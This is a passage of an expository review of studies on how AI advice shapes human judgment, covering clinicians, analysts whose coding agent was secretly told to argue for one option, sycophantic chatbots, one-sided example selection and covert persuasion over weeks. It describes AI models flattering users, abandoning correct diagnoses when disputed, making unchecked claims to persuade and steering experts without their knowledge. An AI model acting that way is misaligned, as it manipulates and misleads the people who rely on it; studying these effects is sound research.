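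In real clinics, it is harder to tell whether physicians reject too much of a model's advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that primary care clinicians in Africa made no changes in response to the model in 62% of encounters, minor changes in 24% and major changes in 13%. One clinician had missed a child's chronic constipation and added a treatment plan after the model flagged it. But an unchanged record can mean that the clinician ignored good advice, rejected bad advice or had already done what the model suggested.

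### What one exchange leaves unknown

In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the model never replied to a physician who disagreed with it. Physicians kept 31 right answers after seeing wrong advice once, but they might have abandoned some of them if the model had defended its advice in a second and third message. Further messages might also have persuaded some of the physicians who rejected correct advice.

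If another round of pushback from the model had led one in three physicians in each of those groups to give way, they would have corrected about 20 more errors and abandoned about 10 more right answers. Accuracy would have risen to 84%, while RSR would have fallen from 65% to about 44%. The true proportions giving way could be quite different, since the physicians who had already resisted once may have been the most certain, or the model may not have produced a better argument.

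The model might also have backed down. Many of the models that Lopez and colleagues tested gave up correct diagnoses when a clinician disputed them. If a physician had wrongly rejected CORA's answer and said so, the model might have apologized and agreed with her error. A fixed answer on a screen can't change in response to an objection, so experiments that use one leave out sycophancy almost entirely.

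Goh and colleagues let physicians chat freely with GPT-4 on two of their four questions. Some physicians challenged it, for example by asking why a particular heart drug was "not the right answer". Another stated a belief about a drug and asked whether it was correct, the kind of question that invites a sycophantic reply. The researchers sorted these messages by type but did not report whether the physicians who challenged GPT-4 were more or less likely to change their answers.

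Physicians may not argue with a model for long when they can stop whenever they like. Wu and colleagues' participants averaged 1.8 exchanges in the cases where they used AI, and those who sent more messages did not score measurably higher or lower. That comparison doesn't show how a longer conversation affects a physician's judgment, because the physicians chose when to stop. Someone who writes a fifth message may have a harder case, or more doubts, than someone who stops after one. To isolate the effect of repeated pushback, researchers would have to decide in advance how many times the model objects.

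## Analysts whose AI agent argues for one option

Most of the physicians in these experiments saw a model's answer once, and their questions had a right answer. Analysts who work with an AI agent use a language model that also carries out work, for example by writing and running code. The agent therefore takes part in a long series of decisions, many of which have more than one defensible answer. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the expert still makes the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

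*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. They all received the same data and a coding agent. The analysis required five decisions, and for each one a hidden coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The difference between analysts whose agents favoured opposite options therefore measures the agent's influence.

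### The farming cooperative

Each analyst advised Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members, on whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4% to justify the service. The analysts had to submit an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8.

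Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the researchers' diagram of the five decisions:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost |
| Comparison method | Compare the farms' productivity levels, adjusting for other differences | Compare how much each group's productivity changed over time |
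| Farms covered | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production, so large farms count for more | Each farm counts equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue the service | Roll it out |

The choice of productivity measure, for example, can decide whether the service meets the board's threshold. In a hypothetical case, farms that take the advice harvest 6% more per hectare but spend 5% more on fertiliser and labour. The service has then raised productivity by 6% per hectare, comfortably above the threshold, but by only about 1% relative to operating cost (1.06 / 1.05), well below it. Both measures are valid, but a cooperative short of land would care more about output per hectare, while one whose members are short of money would care more about output relative to cost.

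A coin flip decided whether an analyst's agent got hidden instructions to argue for yield per hectare or for yield per operating cost. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, says the instructions also required honesty. The agent could not falsify data, and it had to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. Analysts were free to reject the agent's choice or ask for the case for the other measure. In 77% of decisions the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one, and in 39% the analyst never took a position or asked about alternatives.

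### Four registered results

The researchers had registered four estimates, publicly recording which quantities they would calculate. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the lean had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of the lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Option chosen on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
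| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching a side already taken on an analytical decision | 53 points | below 0.001 |

On the analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The 72 points come from this rate, since 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72.

The lean had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, and the trial can't rule out that it had none. With about 25 analysts in each group, the 17-point difference amounts to roughly four people. The agent could still have affected recommendations indirectly, because it had already influenced how analysts produced the estimates they compared with the threshold. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the leans on the analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common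 recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, a difference of about ten analysts out of 50. Exploratory results are more likely to be flukes than registered ones, but this one has an obvious mechanism, since an analytical decision can determine the recommendation. In the invented calculation, the choice of measure alone decides whether the service passes.

The 23-point result would be the most troubling of the four if it were well established. An analyst who estimates a 6% gain and then recommends closing the service has gone against their own evidence, which is hard to explain as a reasonable choice between two good options. With 50 participants and a p-value of 0.110, the trial can neither establish that the agent caused this nor rule it out.

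### Analysts who had already taken a side

The result on switching comes closest to measuring whether analysts keep their own judgment. When an analyst had taken a side and the agent then argued for the other, the analyst switched 60% of the time, according to KIberblick. IT之家 reports that this was 53 points higher than when the agent agreed, which implies that only about 7% switched when it agreed. Even if slightly more than 7% would have switched anyway, most of the switching must have been a response to the agent's opposition.

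The published percentages suggest that this finding rests on few cases. Fifty analysts made 200 analytical decisions in total. If the agent spoke first in 77% of them, analysts took a side first in at most 23%, or about 46 decisions. A fair coin would have set the agent against them in about half of those, leaving roughly 23 cases of opposition and 14 switches. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and the range is wider still if some analysts contributed several cases each. The agent's opposition clearly had an effect, but 60% is only a rough estimate of how often analysts switched when opposed.

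The figure also isn't unusual. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians switched to the model's answer in 127 (58%) of the 219 disagreements in which either the physician or the model was right. Most of those switches corrected an error. The farming analysts had no such chance to benefit from giving way because, if one option was better, their agent was just as likely to argue for the other.

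It is unclear how firmly the analysts held their first view. "Taking a side" could cover anything from a reasoned preference to a passing remark such as "let's use yield per hectare". Deutsch and Gerard's students kept their answers much more often once they had written them down, and the analysts might have switched less often if they had recorded a choice and their reasons before opening the agent. But analysts who spoke up before the agent did probably had the clearest views, and more than half of them seem to have switched.

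### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Each of these figures is less damning on its own than it looks. Someone who finds an argument convincing will naturally use it. The analysts were asked why they had chosen an option, and "because it measures what the land produces" answers that better than "because the agent suggested it". And nearly half of the analysts didn't claim the recommendation as mostly their own.

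The figures show that an analyst's own account is a poor guide to the agent's influence. A board member reading those justifications would see sensible reasons and no sign that an agent had supplied them. The analysts themselves may not have known where their reasons came from. KIberblick reports that none of them suspected that someone had assigned the agent its position, and that those who always followed the agent's lean were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

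People misjudged how much others influenced them long before they had AI agents. Several of Sherif's participants denied that their partner had affected their estimates, though the estimates had plainly shifted. The Transmitter describes an experiment closer to professional work, in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price pulled their valuations as strongly as it did undergraduates'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

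Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether their analysts were persuaded or just went along. Giving the agent's reasons as one's own suggests persuasion, but people can also find reasons for a choice they accepted to save time. The difference would matter little to the cooperative, because a coin flip would have settled the choice of measure either way.

### What the agent was good for

Analysts had sound reasons to work closely with the agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. All 50 analysts in the trial had the agent, and the coin flips decided which option it favored, not who worked with AI. Differences between the people in the two groups could therefore explain some of the gap in flaws, though that gap is very large. A cooperative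 that knew about the agent's hidden leans might still prefer a steered analysis that works to an independent one with a serious flaw.

The agent's skill at coding may also help explain its influence on other decisions. An analyst who has watched it write working code for half an hour may extend that trust to its choice of productivity measure. But Claude's code can be flawless whether it calculates yield per hectare or yield per operating cost. Lange thinks the default in favour of deference no longer applies when a question lies outside the domain where the system has proved itself, as this one does.

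### Was it deference?

The 86% must include many cases in which the analyst had no preference between the two options. In 39% of decisions, analysts took no position and asked about no alternative, which fits this reading. According to KIberblick, the researchers themselves said that many analysts probably had no opinion yet when the agent gave its view. It is doubtful that picking the suggested option counts as deference when both options seem equally good.

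Indifference can't be the whole explanation, because analysts who had taken a side also switched. A choice that seems trivial by itself can also matter in combination with others. Herdagdelen and colleagues argue that when the evidence supports more than one answer, the decision depends on the prior assumptions of whoever makes it. If the analyst leaves four such decisions to the agent, the agent's assumptions strongly influence whether farms keep their advisory service. The cooperative hired an analyst partly to make those decisions with its interests in mind.

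The researchers told the agent to advocate, whereas an ordinary agent might set out both measures and ask which one the board cares about. But when they ran the agent without instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. So an ordinary agent also favours particular options, and they are the same ones for everyone who uses it. In the trial, the coin flips spread the analysts across both options. Outside the trial, many teams using the same model could make the same choices and mistake this for independent agreement, a risk that IT之家 says the researchers call false consensus.

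That answers only half of the objection, because an agent that prefers an option won't necessarily argue for it. An uninstructed agent might drop its choice as soon as an analyst questioned it, as many models did when clinicians disputed their diagnoses. The 72 points therefore measure how much influence a consistent advocate can have, and an ordinary agent may have less, though perhaps not much less. The researchers attribute the influence to "making the case for only one option" and say that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. An agent without hidden instructions can do the same just by proposing a measure, giving a reason and starting to write the code.

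A smaller worry is that the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 of the 50 analysts had begun. Registration guards against choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives a striking result, and registering late weakens that protection. But a 72-point effect hardly depends on such choices, and the two results that a flexible analysis might have made statistically significant were not significant. Repeating the calculations with only the 33 later analysts would be a simple check.

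The lack of a human adviser matters more for conclusions about AI. No analyst worked with a human colleague who had secretly been told to favour one option, so the trial can't show that an agent influences experts more than a person would. KIberblick compares the agent to the person who names the first figure in a meeting, an example of the effect that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described as anchoring in 1974. A capable human assistant who wrote all the code and argued for one measure might have been just as influential. In the forecasting experiment described earlier, people gave a personal AI and a human expert the same weight under one scoring method. The trial does show that experts followed a one-sided collaborator most of the time, which may be more useful for an organisation deciding how to use agents.

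The researchers also acknowledge that they used one task with synthetic data, and that their participants knew the statistical method but were new to farming. An agricultural economist would probably already have a view on how to measure productivity, as a physician does on chest pain. Nearly a third of the analysts also had two years or less of professional experience in analysis.

### Whether expertise protects

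In the farming trial, neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor lower trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. But with 50 people who all knew the same method, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of people in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They asked 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company to think aloud while working on a data-science problem with an AI agent. They classed eight as experts based on the participants' own ratings of their skills and experience.

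Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Unlike the farming task, this one contained a trap, which the instructions disclosed: the data did not record who had left. When the researchers gave the agent the whole task in one prompt, it made up a stand-in for leaving from the same variables it then used for prediction. For example, it might count people as leavers if their meeting hours had dropped, and then "predict" leaving from meeting hours. Such a model scores about 90% or more on accuracy because it has only learned the agent's own rule.

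Experts were more likely to question what the agent did. The four participants who both steered the method themselves and reviewed the output critically were all experts. Experts also averaged 51% on questions about how their model worked, compared with 22% for the others.

Those averages don't show that three of the eight experts scored zero. One of the three had handed the work to several agents at once and ran out of time before reading the result, explaining, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code". Of the 15 people who produced a trained model, 11 had the circular version and didn't notice. They included four of the six experts and seven of the nine others, which is hardly a difference in groups this small. Only two participants noticed or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists.

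People who miss an AI's error are not always deferring to it. Ma and colleagues also asked participants to review a flawed analysis without any AI. About 70% noticed that it had wrongly left out a group of people, but nobody noticed that its written conclusions ignored correlations close to zero. Some of the people who missed the circular model would probably have missed it in a human colleague's work too.

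Even a high level of skill does not always help. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software.

In the think-aloud study, participants who kept more of the decisions for themselves understood their work better but finished less of it. Only two of the eight experts produced a complete working analysis with example results, compared with six of the other 12. One data scientist who understood the model fully had completed an eighth of the required work when time ran out. The data scientist explained this approach by saying, "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it." Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their results, but their results were no better.

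Ma and colleagues present these patterns as hypotheses, because the study was small and the time limit penalised anyone who worked carefully. They also compared how involved people said they would be with how involved they were. Non-experts overestimated their involvement by about one point on a five-point scale, while experts were close to accurate on average. The farming analysts gave poor accounts of the agent's influence, but they were describing where a preference came from, which is harder to know than how much work one has handed over.

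The experts' habits would be of limited use against the agent's leanings in the farming trial, because critical review is meant to find mistakes, and choosing a defensible option isn't a mistake. As Turner observes, an analysis can look sound while depending on judgment calls that its author barely considered. An analyst could check every line of the agent's code and confirm that it calculates yield per hectare correctly, without ever asking why it doesn't calculate yield per operating cost instead.

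## Agreeable and challenging models compared

The agent in the farming trial argued for its assigned option whatever the analyst thought, whereas a sycophantic model's position depends on the user's. A model that agrees with people's first view might make them hold it more firmly, and one that challenges it might make them hold it less firmly. Several recent experiments have tested this by randomly assigning people to more or less agreeable chatbots.

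The participants were mostly members of the public who worked on unfamiliar puzzles, personal quarrels or political opinions. The effects probably run in the same direction for professionals, since a one-sided selection of evidence can mislead anyone who doesn't know how the model selected it, but their size may differ. A physician can judge an argument about chest pain better than most people can judge one about company earnings. But she may also start with a firmer view, and models tend to defer more to users who say they are physicians.

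### A sycophantic model that still changed people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest of these experiments in March 2026, with about 1,500 US adults. Each person faced ten of 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill or choosing how much to give a stranger. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat or after a few minutes with either a standard chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The default opening message to the chatbot stated that leaning.

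The standard chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. The researchers also sent the opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including some released in 2026. All gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average, with no significant trend since 2024.

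Conlon and Schwardmann measured the effect on decisions by comparing the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, these averages were about 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices in a task vary). The standard chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. If one side would have given a stranger $2 on average and the other $1, an effect of that size would leave them about 79 cents apart.

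With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.03 standard deviations narrower than without a chat, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra sycophancy therefore removed most of the convergence but did not push people further apart than they would have been without AI. Of 249 experts who predicted the standard chatbot's effect, 82% wrongly thought it would widen the gap.

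Convergence is not always an improvement, and most of the tasks had no right answer. In those that did, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the standard chatbot. The results are averages, so some people may have become more entrenched while a larger number moved the other way.

### Whether people discount flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect chatbots to be sycophantic and correct for it. Suppose someone is leaning towards investing $70 of $100 in the stock fund. The model's information supports investing $40, but the model adds $10 in the direction of the user's view and recommends $50. A user who expects this subtracts the $10 and gets back to $40. If a more sycophantic model adds $25 and recommends $65, a user who still subtracts only $10 will take the advice as $55 and move less from the original $70.

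This account explains why more sycophancy weakened the convergence. It also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, although frequent users may simply trust AI more. Supporting and opposing considerations had roughly equal and opposite associations with people's choices, which is further evidence for the account. If people had taken every point at face value, a chatbot that mostly gave supporting points should have driven them apart.

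But the chatbot also supplied facts and calculations, and choices converged more in conversations with more of them. A model can praise someone's estimate of a tax bill and then calculate a different figure, which the user needs only to read. The researchers did not measure discounting directly, and their comparisons between conversations are correlational.

Interviews in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) suggest how such a discount might work. The 24 novices had solved problems with two chatbots, and most could not tell their response styles apart. Yet half of the novices described real chatbots giving inconsistent answers to keep agreeing with the user. People may therefore distrust chatbots' praise in general without noticing when one flatters them more than usual. A physician who has used the same product for months could have a good sense of how agreeable it is, and be misled when an update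 changes that, as an OpenAI update did in April 2025.

### Quarrels and political opinions

Agreement looks more harmful in Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On seven-point scales, those who got the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship than the other group did.

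The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined being one party to a dispute and read a single reply. Online readers had judged that party to be in the wrong. An endorsing reply raised people's sense of being right by 1.5 to 2 points compared with a disapproving one. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

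In one of these experiments, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but its endorsement influenced their judgment just as much. This counts against the idea that general distrust of AI is enough to protect people. It is weaker evidence against Conlon and Schwardmann's account, because someone can think an AI is less competent than a person without expecting it to flatter them. Many participants described the endorsing chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

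Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from their comparison groups. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. The one-point difference could be due to endorsement making people surer, disapproval making them less sure, or both. Conlon and Schwardmann could compare each chatbot with no chat. When they compared their two chatbots with each other, they too found the more agreeable one left people closer to their first leanings.

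Whether people seem to like sycophancy also depends on what it is compared with. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated endorsing replies as higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the standard one. People may prefer approval to disapproval but not want more approval than a standard chatbot gives.

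The tasks differed as well. A chatbot asked about a quarrel has only the user's account, and the most useful missing information is often how the other person saw it. Cheng and colleagues found that replies endorsing the user were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. A chatbot asked about taxes can calculate the answer whatever the user believes. A clinical question resembles both, because the model can draw on medical literature that the physician hasn't read but has only what she has told it about the patient.

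*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. In the first, according to PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average*, participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after talking to a chatbot. Some talked to a sycophantic chatbot, some to a disagreeable one and others to one without special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats.

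Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. But Conlon and Schwardmann report that the standard models in these experiments had no effect on attitudes. In both studies, therefore, an ordinary chatbot did not entrench people's views on average, but the results differed for chatbots instructed to flatter.

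The difference in subject may explain the disagreement. Many people already know the main arguments about gun control and are loyal to one side, so a flattering chatbot has little new information to offset its praise. Few people have thought about how to divide a budget in an economics experiment, so even a flattering chatbot is likely to mention something they had missed. The outcomes also differed. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks paid people according to their choices, whereas people lose no money by reporting a stronger opinion on a rating scale. No experiment has yet varied the subject and the outcome separately, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

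### Evidence chosen to fit the user's view

A model can mislead someone by showing them only examples that fit what they already think, even without false statements or compliments. Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a number game based on a 1960 experiment by Peter Wason. They told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule, then asked them to guess the rule and rate their confidence. GPT-5.1 then showed a new sequence that obeyed the rule, and participants guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess a narrower rule, such as "even numbers going up by two".

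The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for choosing the sequences:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

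The chatbot without instructions on how to choose sequences had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. With both, people became more confident, but more than 90% remained wrong. A fifth chatbot was told to praise participants but not how to choose sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Adding praise did not worsen the results, so the choice of sequences probably caused most of the harm. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did.

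An example chosen to match a participant's guess can make the participant overconfident. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 20. Only eight sequences fit "even numbers going up by two", while 1,000 fit "any three even numbers", counting every order and allowing repeats. If the chatbot picks at random from the sequences that obey the rule, it is 125 times as likely to show 8-10-12 under the narrow rule as under the broad one. Someone who assumes random selection should therefore become much more confident in the narrow rule. But a chatbot that picks examples to match the participant's guess would show 8-10-12 under either rule, so the example is no evidence of which rule is correct.

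Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even perfect reasoners with no bias or desire to be right will make this error if they don't know how the model selects its examples. Each person becomes more confident in their own guess, but the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth.

Conlon and Schwardmann assume that users know roughly how a chatbot slants its replies, while Batista and Griffiths assume that they don't. Each assumption suits its own experiment, because people have often seen chatbots agree with their plans, but few have reason to suspect that one is choosing number sequences to please them. In the decision tasks, more than a third of the considerations that the standard chatbot raised also went against the user's leaning, so users had some reasons to reconsider even if they didn't discount the considerations that supported it.

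The physician could run into the same problem if she asked which of her patient's findings support an embolism. The model might list the sudden breathlessness and the pain on breathing in. The patient does have both, but they also occur in pneumonia, and the model would have picked them because they fit the diagnosis she named.

The chatbot that contradicted people's guesses lowered their confidence by about 21 points, but they did not find the rule significantly more often than people whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. People shown random sequences, chosen without regard to their guesses, found the rule much more often. More people dropped out of that group, but even counting all the dropouts as failures, about a quarter of the group found the rule. A model that hasn't seen a professional's assessment may therefore be more useful to her than one instructed to dispute it.

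The game also can't test how a challenge affects someone who is right, because the chatbot could contradict a guess only with a real sequence that didn't fit it, and no such sequence exists for the correct rule. In ordinary use, a model can challenge a correct diagnosis with weak or invented arguments, and the farming trial suggests that a one-sided argument can sway experts even when neither option is better.

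### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People sometimes have no initial view to reinforce. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether access to AI changes how willing people are to withhold an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

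In some groups, participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by withholding an answer. The table shows the share of questions on which people withheld an answer.

| Experiment | No payment: without AI | No payment: with AI | Payment: without AI | Payment: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI on request | 36% | 6% | not tested | not tested |
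| Recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| Participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Reminder of the payment before each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without payment, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Some people therefore gave the AI's wrong answer to a question they would have got right alone. Payment made people consult the AI less and answer somewhat more accurately, but those with AI still declined to answer far less often than those without it.

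Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Newer models often got most of the same questions right, and someone used to correct answers from AI could reasonably expect another. The experiments show how people behave when a model fails without warning. Showing whether access to AI makes people too ready to answer in general would require a version with mostly correct advice.

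The researchers also suggest that having an answer available lowers how confident people need to be before they respond. A simpler explanation is that the AI may have made people much too confident without changing this threshold. Under the payment rule, answering pays off on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, so by their own estimate they were usually right to answer. Those without AI averaged 37.7 and still answered 79% of the time, which suggests their threshold was already low.

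Higher confidence is a poor sign that a conversation has helped. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more confident after talking to the standard chatbot, and on tasks with a right answer they also became more accurate. But people who saw the AI's answers about films became more confident and less accurate.

A physician often has good reason to leave a diagnosis open until a scan comes back. If a model gives her a fluent argument for pneumonia while she is still undecided, she may stop looking before she has enough evidence, even though she had no earlier diagnosis to abandon. An experiment that requires every participant to name a diagnosis at the start would miss this effect.

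## Whether influence builds over repeated exchanges and lasts

A language model that a physician uses every day may answer her objections two or three times in one conversation and comment on hundreds of her patients over a year. When the system is down, she has to make a diagnosis alone, possibly still influenced by its past advice. Influence could grow during a conversation without growing over the year, or fade overnight and return with the next case, so each possibility needs its own evidence.

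### More rounds in one conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed politics with models instructed to persuade them. Their opinions moved 41–52% further than those of people who read one fixed message. The conversations averaged seven turns, each a message from the participant and a reply. But the models also responded to what participants said, which a fixed message can't do, so the comparison doesn't show whether each additional turn adds to the effect.

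Comparing long conversations with short ones doesn't show whether influence builds over repeated exchanges if participants decide when to stop. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), some participants had exactly four turns and others had between two and ten, but the second group also chose their own topics, so any difference between the groups can't be attributed to conversation length alone.

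Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, provide a better clue, because they varied how much a model could say per turn while the number of turns stayed about the same. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on political opinions, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who had researched the issues and earned bonuses for doing well. The models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

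The models averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the effect fell by 4.2 points, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Conversations lasted about as long with the limits (6.4 turns) as without them (6.5), so the models' advantage came from what they fitted into each turn rather than from longer conversations.

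Much of that consisted of factual claims. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and restricted ones about 12, and across the experiments, the groups of persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and participants could barely tell which partners were making things up. If persuasion comes from the claims, another round should matter mainly when it adds new ones. A model that restates its case for pneumonia would add little, while one that answers each objection with new figures, as GPT-4 did with the consultants, could keep persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, because they never varied the number of rounds.

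The experts in these experiments tried to persuade members of the public, who gave opinions on policy with nothing at stake, so the results don't show how well experts resist persuasion. The experiments found that a model can persuade people by making many claims, whether or not the claims are true. The models' advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0).

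No experiment appears to have directly tested repeated pushback on professionals, for example by randomly assigning them to face one, three or five objections from a model. Professionals who can choose when to end the exchange may do so well before five objections, as most of the physicians in Wu and colleagues' study did.

### Many cases and many weeks

Advice on earlier cases can change how someone judges the next one, even before they see any advice on it. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this by showing participants groups of 12 faces for half a second and asking whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but 50 people who worked alone answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition system on those answers, and it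 exaggerated the bias, answering "more sad" 65% of the time.

New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they gave an answer, saw the system's answer and could then change their own. They changed 32.7% of their answers when the system disagreed, whereas participants who saw another person's answers changed 11.3%. Participants who could answer again without any advice changed about 4%.

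The more important result is in the participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing any advice on that group of faces. The table shows how often those answers were "more sad" in the first and last of six blocks.

| Source of the advice | What participants believed | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Another person | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
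| Another person | Another person | 51.5% on average, with no significant change | |

In a second task, people estimated what share of a field of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated the share made people's own estimates drift upwards, and the drift grew over five blocks. An accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate, and this effect also grew. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally strong. People learned from the algorithm in both cases, so whether its growing influence was harmful depended on its accuracy.

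How often a professional keeps her initial assessment could be a misleading measure of her independence if those assessments drift toward the model's. Suppose a physician disagrees with the model in 30 of her first 100 cases and gives way in ten. A year later, she has absorbed the model's habits, disagrees in only 12 of 100 cases and gives way in four. She still keeps her answer in two-thirds of the disagreements, and she reverses herself less often only because her first answers now resemble the model's.

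Glickman and Sharot's participants judged faces they had seen only briefly, so the task was more like Sherif's moving-light experiment than like making a diagnosis. The system also gave answers without arguments. Newer experiments with language models have followed people for weeks and found weaker signs of growing influence.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 US voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began to argue against their users' views on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, and weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. In another group, a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against people's views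 moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot had few openings to persuade. Forty percent of the participants it was meant to persuade never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. However, the third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The effect was also larger among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey (0.099) than among those who had done so within a week (0.059). People were not randomly assigned to those groups, but the pattern fits influence that fades between conversations instead of accumulating.

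A model that gives clinical advice has a much better opportunity to influence its user than one whose subject comes up only occasionally, because the physician asks about the diagnosis every time.

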